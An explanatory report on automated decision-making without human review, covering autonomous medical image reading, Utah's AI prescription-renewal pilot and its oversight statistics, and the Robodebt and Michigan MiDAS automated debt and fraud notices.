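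A driver also does physical jobs. American rules require truck drivers to place warning devices on the road around a stopped truck, which no one can do if the cab is empty. On 7 October 2026, the federal government approved a five-year exemption that lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Hayek reports that companies using it must report any crash that happens while the beacons are on or should be on.

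## Reading medical images without a doctor

When software overlooks a tumour, its report looks like any other normal report and the patient may not learn of the error for years, whereas a driverless car's serious mistakes usually leave evidence on the road. Regulators have still allowed some programs to read medical images alone for narrow tasks, such as detecting diabetic eye disease or signing off normal chest X-rays. A Swedish breast-screening trial replaced one of the usual two radiologists with AI for most women.

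### Sensitivity and specificity

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom it detects, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%, and 200 of them have the disease. The test detects 174 of the 200 and misses 26. It clears 720 of the 800 healthy people and sends the other 80 to a specialist unnecessarily. Of the 746 people it clears, 26 (3.5%) have the disease.

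If only 50 of the 1,000 had the disease, the same test would miss six or seven people, and fewer than 1% of those it cleared would have it. A program can therefore look safer in a healthier population without reading images any better.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on where the organization sets the cut-off for calling an image abnormal. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. At the lowest setting, the program would flag every image, so it would miss no abnormalities but save no work.

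### The test for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy damages the back of the eye and causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose their sight each year. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a program called IDx-DR to detect the disease. The program is now called LumineticsCore, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that it was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the image.

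A member of a clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks their quality and prompts the staff member to retake them if necessary. A second looks for signs such as small haemorrhages and decides whether the patient has more than mild disease. If the photographs are still inadequate after several attempts and eye drops, the program gives no diagnosis. This happened to 33 of 852 patients in the trial, and ten of those 33 had the disease, so a clinic has to refer such patients to a specialist.

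The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites in 2017. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes before and had four hours of training. For comparison, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional images, which three expert readers graded. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company from accessing the results.

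The researchers had agreed the endpoints with the FDA in advance. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, with targets of 85% and 82.5%. The program achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial ruled out a sensitivity below 75% but did not show that the true figure was above 85%. The program missed 25 of 198 patients with the disease, but it detected all 16 with the most advanced form.

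The program's sensitivity of 87% was higher than that of ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly in earlier studies, whose average sensitivities against the same grading standard were 33%, 34% and 73%. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. If half of the patients with the disease saw an ophthalmologist who detected 73% of cases, doctors would find about 37% of all cases. Many patients would not otherwise have their eyes examined, so for them the program does not replace a doctor's check.

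The authorization covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, who need a doctor anyway. The program is designed to detect only one disease. It did not flag six patients with an enlarged optic cup, about two of whom probably had glaucoma, or 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. An ophthalmologist examining the same eyes might have noticed these signs.

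The measured accuracy of IDx-DR varies with the setting and the grading standard. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than IDx-DR had in clinics. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch validation with a sensitivity of 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, sensitivity and specificity both fell when the researchers counted patients without a usable image.

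### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, a chest X-ray program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, performs an easier task than full diagnosis. It issues a final report only when it classifies a film as normal with high confidence, and leaves every other film to a radiologist. According to MedImaging International's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement* (2022), ChestLink was the first fully autonomous imaging product with a CE mark, which allows it to be sold in the European Union.

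Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial program of this kind on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The program cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all X-rays. It also wrongly cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal ones, which gave it a sensitivity of 99.1%. The hospitals' radiology reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, though some of that gap may come from minor findings that radiologists saw no reason to report. The gap was smaller for critical abnormalities, with a sensitivity of 99.8% for the program and 93.5% for the reports.

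Plesner's group tried three cut-offs in a second Danish study of 1,961 patients. Films counted as unremarkable if they showed no findings or only minor ones from a list fixed in advance. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the rates used to calculate the numbers in this table.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared, of 730 | Other films wrongly cleared, of 1,231 |
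|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 | 25 |

Moving from the strictest cut-off to the middle one clears 15 more unremarkable films for each extra miss. The next step clears only about three per extra miss, so a hospital would need a strong reason to take it.

The program had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports at all three settings, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*. But when the researchers set it to about the same sensitivity as the reports, its rate of critical misses was 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists (HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest X-ray*). Plesner thinks this is because radiologists know why the patient came in, information the program lacks. He concludes that a program working alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe.

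The amount of work ChestLink saves depends mostly on who is being X-rayed. Its vendor, Oxipit, reports that it could clear 15–20% of about 20,000 films in a validation at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands (*Transforming radiology workflows*). Oxipit also reports that, at a large public clinic in Vilnius, it clears about 80% of films from occupational health checks, where most people are healthy (*Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance*).

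The Vilnius clinic is the clearest case of real deployment. The doctor conducting the health check can act on ChestLink's result without waiting for a radiologist. But Oxipit also notes that payment rules still require radiologists to sign off all reports. If they sign after the patient has left, the clinic has, at least on paper, moved from reviewing results before doctors act on them to reviewing them afterward. In Leiden, a physician still validates every result. According to Oxipit, the Norwegian hospital trust Vestre Viken planned to start by giving its radiologists draft reports and to consider dropping their review later.

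### One radiologist instead of two

According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently and hold a conference if necessary. These programmes can remove one radiologist and still have the other look at every image.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The radiologists could also see the program's findings.

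The first analysis, a safety check on 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this difference was not quite statistically significant, so the analysis showed only that detection had not fallen. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports later results of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a rise of 29%, with 44% less reading work and no significant rise in false positives. If one radiologist still reads every mammogram, the reading work can fall by at most 50%, so MASAI achieved most of the possible saving. Saving much more would require letting the AI clear some women alone.

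A higher detection rate does not show how many cancers the readers missed, so researchers also track interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next appointment. In MASAI's latest results, the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported reading was no worse. Sensitivity rose by 6.7% with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This evidence is much stronger than that from the chest X-ray studies because it comes from a randomized trial in a working screening programme. It supports replacing the second radiologist for most women, but it does not support replacing the first.

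### Why AI did not help radiologists on average

If a program reads better than most doctors, a doctor who sees its answer might do better still. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. Some read the same patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings to forget their earlier answers. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

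The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have come closer to the specialists by copying it. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average hides two opposite effects. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and got worse when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a person combines two pieces of evidence:

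log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. An ideal reasoner sets both b, the weight on the AI's prediction, and d, the weight on their own reading, to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to that reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (b was smaller than d). They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray.

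Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI responds to the same shadow, and its prediction alone would raise even odds to 4 to 1. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again, reaching 16 to 1, or 94%. If the prediction is based only on the shadow, the probability should stay at 80%. Even giving the AI half weight (b = 0.5) produces odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, which is too high.

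In this model, giving the AI too little weight can only reduce its benefit, while double counting can make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend giving most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. This is selective automation, as with the banks' cheques, except that the organization also hides the AI's prediction from the person who handles the remaining cases.

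The main objection is that this gives up information. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but an ideal combination of human and AI readings would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Agarwal and colleagues accept that many more cases should go to radiologists using AI if training could correct the radiologists' mistakes. The specialists' average is also an opinion, not a confirmed diagnosis, although the results held under several other definitions of the correct answer.

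Doctors may change how they use AI as they gain experience with it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while patient mortality did not change. The drop in rejections could mean that the radiologists learned when to trust the AI, or that they checked it less carefully as their workload grew.

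### Payment, law and late discovery

Autonomous reading often saves little time. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and each takes three to four minutes to read. If ChestLink cleared 15–20% of them, it would save roughly 170 to 310 hours, or four to eight working weeks for one radiologist. A hospital saves even less where payment rules require a signature on every report. IDx-DR offers a larger benefit because it provides examinations that many patients would otherwise go without.

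Legal responsibility is also unsettled. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that autonomous reporting is unlawful in Britain because radiation rules require a human to sign the final report. Instructions for radiology software usually hold the professional who uses it responsible for the decision, but autonomous reading involves no such person. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital. Oxipit says that Dutch law and the EU's AI Act require a physician to validate results, so Leiden still needs a doctor despite the software's CE mark. Patients may object too. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

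A hospital also can't assume that a program will perform as well on its own patients as it did in a trial. Nash and colleagues warn that accuracy can change with the patient population, the equipment and the definition of disease. Even a "normal" chest X-ray has no standard definition, and one that looks healthy may not be reassuring if the patient is a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss.

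False alarms are discovered quickly because a radiologist or specialist examines the patient next. Misses can stay hidden until symptoms appear, and even then it is uncertain whether a reader should have caught the cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look back at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 31% and nothing that a reader could have been expected to notice in the other 69%. A hospital would greatly overestimate its error rate if it counted every interval cancer as a reading error, and would probably underestimate it if it waited for complaints.

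Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists reread a random sample of the films the AI has cleared. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared films has a critical abnormality, radiologists would have to reread 3,000 and find none, by the rule of three. In Leiden, that would be about 65% to 87% of a year's cleared films, so the check would use up most of the time the program saved in the first year.

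## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Few of the organizations described so far said in advance how many cases a person would check before the machine worked alone. Utah put such a rule in a contract with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. Under the contract, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and asthma. Doctors approve every renewal at first, then review renewals after they have gone out, and finally review only a sample.

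Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to authorize a prescription renewal. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The state published the office's contract with Doctronic as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but the text is final, and all three parties signed it in October 2025. Doctronic opened its renewal service around the new year and charged $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

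### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and checks that the name is the patient's. If it can't do this, the process ends and the patient gets an email address for technical support. Otherwise, the system looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.

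The chatbot then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks about other medicines and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to the pharmacy. If they don't, it sends the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can also refer it to a doctor.

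The system can't start a new drug or change a dose, and its list of about 190 drugs contains no controlled substances. A licensed prescriber has already decided that the drug suits the patient, so the AI only has to check whether anything has changed. But some changes are hard to notice. A patient whose kidneys are failing may feel well for months on a dose that is no longer safe, and so have nothing to report when the chatbot asks.

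### Three phases without a pass mark

The agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but that each group of medications now advances separately after 250 of its own, if the office approves. The new rule is much stricter, because under the old one a good record that consisted mostly of blood-pressure pills could have ended prior review for blood thinners as well.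 The drug list has at least nine classes, so if these are the groups, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase two.

Phase two may have become less strict. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10% of cases in that phase, not all of them. For 1,000 patients with one renewal each, that means 100 reviews instead of 1,000. If reviewers found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the serious error rate below 0.3% after 1,000 reviews, but only below 3% after 100.

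The final phase would detect problems slowly. Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals a month and five are seriously wrong. A random 5% sample would miss all five in about 77% of months.

Doctronic's signed agreement also lists benchmarks for each phase, including the share of requests the AI approves and how often doctors agree with it, but gives no numbers for them. The office says in its FAQ that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate, and that companies that miss a benchmark can't advance. Without a rate in the agreement, the office could approve the move to phase two at 99% agreement or at 90%.

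### What "over 98%" tests

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which a human reviewer reaches the machine's decision. Utah set thresholds for this rate in a later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

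The first test allows four disagreements, and the second allows nine. The table shows how often systems with different true agreement rates would pass each test, assuming requests are independent.

| True agreement rate | Passes first test | Passes second test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 98% | 44% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

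A system that doctors disagree with 3% of the time has about one chance in eight of passing the first test and almost none of passing the second. But by the second test, its prescriptions are already reaching patients without prior review. Even a good system that doctors disagree with only 1% of the time would fail at least one test more often than it passed both.

These odds assume that doctors notice everything they would object to. Suppose a careful doctor would dispute 4% of a system's decisions. With careful reviewers, the system would pass the first test about 3% of the time. If the reviewers noticed only half of the disputable decisions, the system would appear to have a 98% agreement rate and would pass 44% of the time.

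### The first results

In May 2026 Utah released Doctronic's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Doctors judged 31% of the escalations overcautious.

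In every 100 requests, the first doctor accepted about 66 of the AI's 72 recommendations and 19 of its 28 escalations, for a total of 85 agreements. A program that approved every request would have matched the doctors on about 74. The AI's screening was therefore better than automatic approval, but by less than the 91% figure might suggest.

The doctors who reviewed the cases weren't necessarily biased, but they worked for Doctronic, which needs good results to advance, and they were judging recommendations that the AI had already made. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If it contained 100 recommended renewals, an agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. With 1,000, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

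The 97% figure depends on a second-reader rule that can only raise the agreement rate. The second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. Suppose the second doctor, like the first, would have wanted more information in 9% of all the recommended renewals. Both wanted it in 3%, so each alone would have wanted it in another 6%, and both would have approved only 85%. The agreement rate would then be 97% if approval by either doctor was enough, 91% if only the first doctor's decision counted, and 85% if both had to approve.

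On the same assumption, the two doctors would agree with each other in 88% of cases. This fits the claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, that doctors agree with the AI as often as with one another. The 88% figure also makes Legion's 98% harder to interpret. If doctors reviewing Legion's cases disagree with one another as often as Doctronic's seem to, no system could reach 98% unless the reviewers deferred to it. Psychiatric renewals may be easier to agree on, but Utah would have to measure agreement between doctors to find out.

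Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates. The benefit would depend on whether the software can identify unnecessary escalations. If it approved half of the escalated cases at random, doctors would have wanted more information in about ten of every 14 of those approvals. The state's office says it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

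### Agreement with a doctor is not proof of safety

Before the pilot, Doctronic had reported a higher figure. Its proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the company's treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. The study did not test the task that Utah authorized, because urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while a renewal depends on what has changed since a doctor last saw the patient.

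The study also seems to have used a loose measure of whether treatment plans matched. The AI's leading diagnosis differed from the doctor's in 95 of the 500 visits (19%), but their plans failed to match in only four, so at least 91 visits had "aligned" plans despite different leading diagnoses. That may be harmless if both conditions call for rest and fluids, but such agreement is weak evidence that the AI would notice that a patient should stop taking a blood thinner.

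In the Utah pilot, the doctors judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot misses a new kidney disease, the doctor may miss it too. Both will then approve the drug, and the error would count as agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that may be in a full medical record but missing from a pharmacy record, including blood tests, new diagnoses and decisions to stop a drug. It acknowledges that such information matters most in chronic illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

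Like an average error rate, the agreement rate ignores severity. Utah partly addresses this by having disagreements rated for risk. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, listed the highest rating so far as "minor-to-moderate risk" and said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. But doctors were checking every renewal, so the lack of reported incidents is evidence about the AI and the doctors together. A separate security test found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

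### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

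The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. It also invited the Board to examine the data and help assess future proposals. The doctor's approval was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it will no longer apply once a group of drugs reaches phase two. Officials wrote that the company must first show "consistent safety", but they did not specify what agreement rate or how many serious errors would decide whether it had.

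The state makes a better argument when it compares the AI with ordinary practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its memorandum that doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already issue an emergency refill without a doctor's authorization, for up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and they may go without the drug if they can't renew it through a chatbot. These are fair comparisons, but the pilot has not yet shown that it helps such patients, and the office said in the spring that it had no robust evidence of benefits.

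After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office proposed stricter rules for several of them:

- removal of flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat
- questions about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent clots, with recent blood tests on file and a doctor's visit at about 90 days
- no automatic renewal of short courses of steroids
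- a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug

The memorandum says elsewhere that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with these blood tests. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, because of the harm an error could cause, regardless of their agreement rates.

The office also recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical record or have a free telehealth appointment, but it decided against requiring either. A patient who refuses has to give a reason.

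Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Such a cap would raise the company's removal threshold. If a doctor's review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, the threshold is an error rate of about 3% when each error costs the company $200, compared with 0.03% when each costs $20,000. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot, and it now states in its FAQ that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

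Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks an AI should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors before it gets what amounts to a medical licence, though he doesn't oppose AI prescribing, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, has warned that using AI without a doctor's input poses serious risks. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, fears companies will change such systems after approval without facing the same scrutiny again, TechTarget reports. She is also on Utah's list of healthcare AI advisers.

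### Newer pilots

Utah has started an independent review of Doctronic's reported results and plans to have outside evaluators examine new proposals. Independent evaluation would deal with the problem that Doctronic employs the reviewers if the evaluators judge cases themselves, but not if they only check that Doctronic has reported its doctors' decisions correctly.

Utah's newer pilots go beyond renewals. Nolla Health's AI can diagnose mild to moderate acne from photographs and answers to set questions, then choose a cream or gel from an approved list. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, doctors review prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and after that they review a weekly sample. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the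 AI's recommendations. A wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart drug, and the patient can see whether it is working. Utah therefore has some reason to accept a shorter trial, even though the AI is starting a treatment rather than renewing one.

For this kind of pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says two independent doctors must approve each prescription at first. To advance, the AI must reach an agreement rate of at least 95% and not miss a single "hard stop", such as pregnancy or severe acne, across hundreds of cases. The second condition takes severity into account, but only cases with a hard stop can test it. If 30 of 300 patients have one and the AI catches all 30, its true miss rate could still be as high as about one in ten.

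Two more companies, August AI for renewals and Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy, had approval but had not begun by 8 October 2026. The state's slides for the Board mention about 40 further proposals.

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In August it was still in phase one, and a doctor was approving every prescription. Becker's had nevertheless described the program in January as running "without physician involvement". The first 12 months of Doctronic's agreement ended in October 2026, and the company needs the office's approval to continue. As of late October, neither the state nor the companies had publicly reported that any pilot had left phase one.

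## Automated debt and fraud notices in Australia and Michigan

In the 2010s, two public agencies used computers to accuse people of owing money without having a caseworker check each accusation, and the accusations were usually wrong. Australia's Department of Human Services sent debt notices to current and former benefit recipients under a scheme now known as Robodebt. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to find claimants guilty of fraud.

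Neither system used machine learning. Both matched data by comparing one set of official records with another, then applied rules that people had written. Fixed rules give the same result for the same data, even when that result is wrong. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun notes that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system". AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) adds that programs of this kind tend to behave more predictably than those developed from data.

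### How averaging creates a debt

Australian income support depends on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures came from employers and often covered a whole year. The department had compared the two for years. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the public inquiry's final report, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to give more detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after these steps.

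Under Robodebt, the department sent recipients a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the program spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and claimed back the difference, plus a 10% penalty.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A woman works from July to December, then claims the benefit while she studies from January to June. The Australian financial year begins in July, so both periods fall in the same year, and her tax record for that year shows an income of A$26,000.

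| Per fortnight | July–December (13 fortnights) | January–June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | none | A$500 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | not claimed | A$100 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | A$400 |

The program calculates a debt of 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, and the penalty raises it to A$5,720, but she owes nothing. All the records are correct, and the error comes entirely from assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight. Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, had also worked for half a year and studied for the other half.

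Few recipients had the steady income that the rule assumed. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the inquiry, reports on Austaxpolicy that fewer than 3% of youth payment recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. The share was about 5% for the main unemployment benefit and 5–10% for parenting payments.

In 2014, before it sent any notices, the department compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand. Just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure includes small differences, so it is not the share of people who owed nothing, but it was a clear reason to check debts calculated by averaging.

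In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. In total, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of them paid back some A$751 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

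### The warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 a briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, said that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the findings, officials had dealt with the legal objection by removing the references to averaging. The proposal also said that the method of calculating overpayments would not change.

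In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the earlier legal advice. Officials falsely replied that they had changed the plan to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. It continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it did not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had acted corruptly, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including Morrison.

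### Fraud findings in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had obtained them by fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). One of its rules, similar to Robodebt's, averaged the wages an employer had reported for a quarter over the whole quarter.

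Suppose a man earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks, correctly reporting no wages. Averaging his earnings over the whole quarter gives $600 a week, so he appears to have hidden seven weeks of pay. Even if he had been overpaid, wage records alone could not show that he meant to deceive.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed those made since October 2013. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results. Reviewers reversed 85% (about 34,200) of the 40,195 unappealed fraud findings that the program had made on its own. They reversed 44% of another 22,589 cases, in which the program had flagged the case and passed it to an investigator. The better-known reversal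 rate of 93%, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

These reversals allow a rough estimate of how many unjustified fraud findings the investigators stopped. Suppose they received the same mix of cases as the program decided alone, and never dismissed a genuine fraud. Then for every 15 justified findings, they would have stopped about 73 of the 85 unjustified ones and let 12 through. This catch rate of 86% is slightly better than the careful clerk's 80%. But the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

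A reversed fraud finding doesn't always mean the person was owed the money. The agency said most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which attributes 72% of an earlier batch of 6,872 reversals to averaged wages. The two statements cover different sets of cases, which may partly explain the conflict.

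Claimants who appealed usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit that found only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. But appeals resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. A second audit found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

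### Why the errors did not stop the notices

Both agencies expected people to disprove the accusations against them. Under Robodebt, the Australian department asked people to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had since closed. Michigan's agency later had trouble getting such evidence itself, as many employers did not comply when it asked them for weekly wages during its review.

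Failing to respond also counted against people. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients contacted the department. Letters went to old addresses, and the department had deliberately left out a telephone number so that people would respond online. People who replied could also be disadvantaged, because if they confirmed that the yearly total was right, the program averaged it without warning them first.

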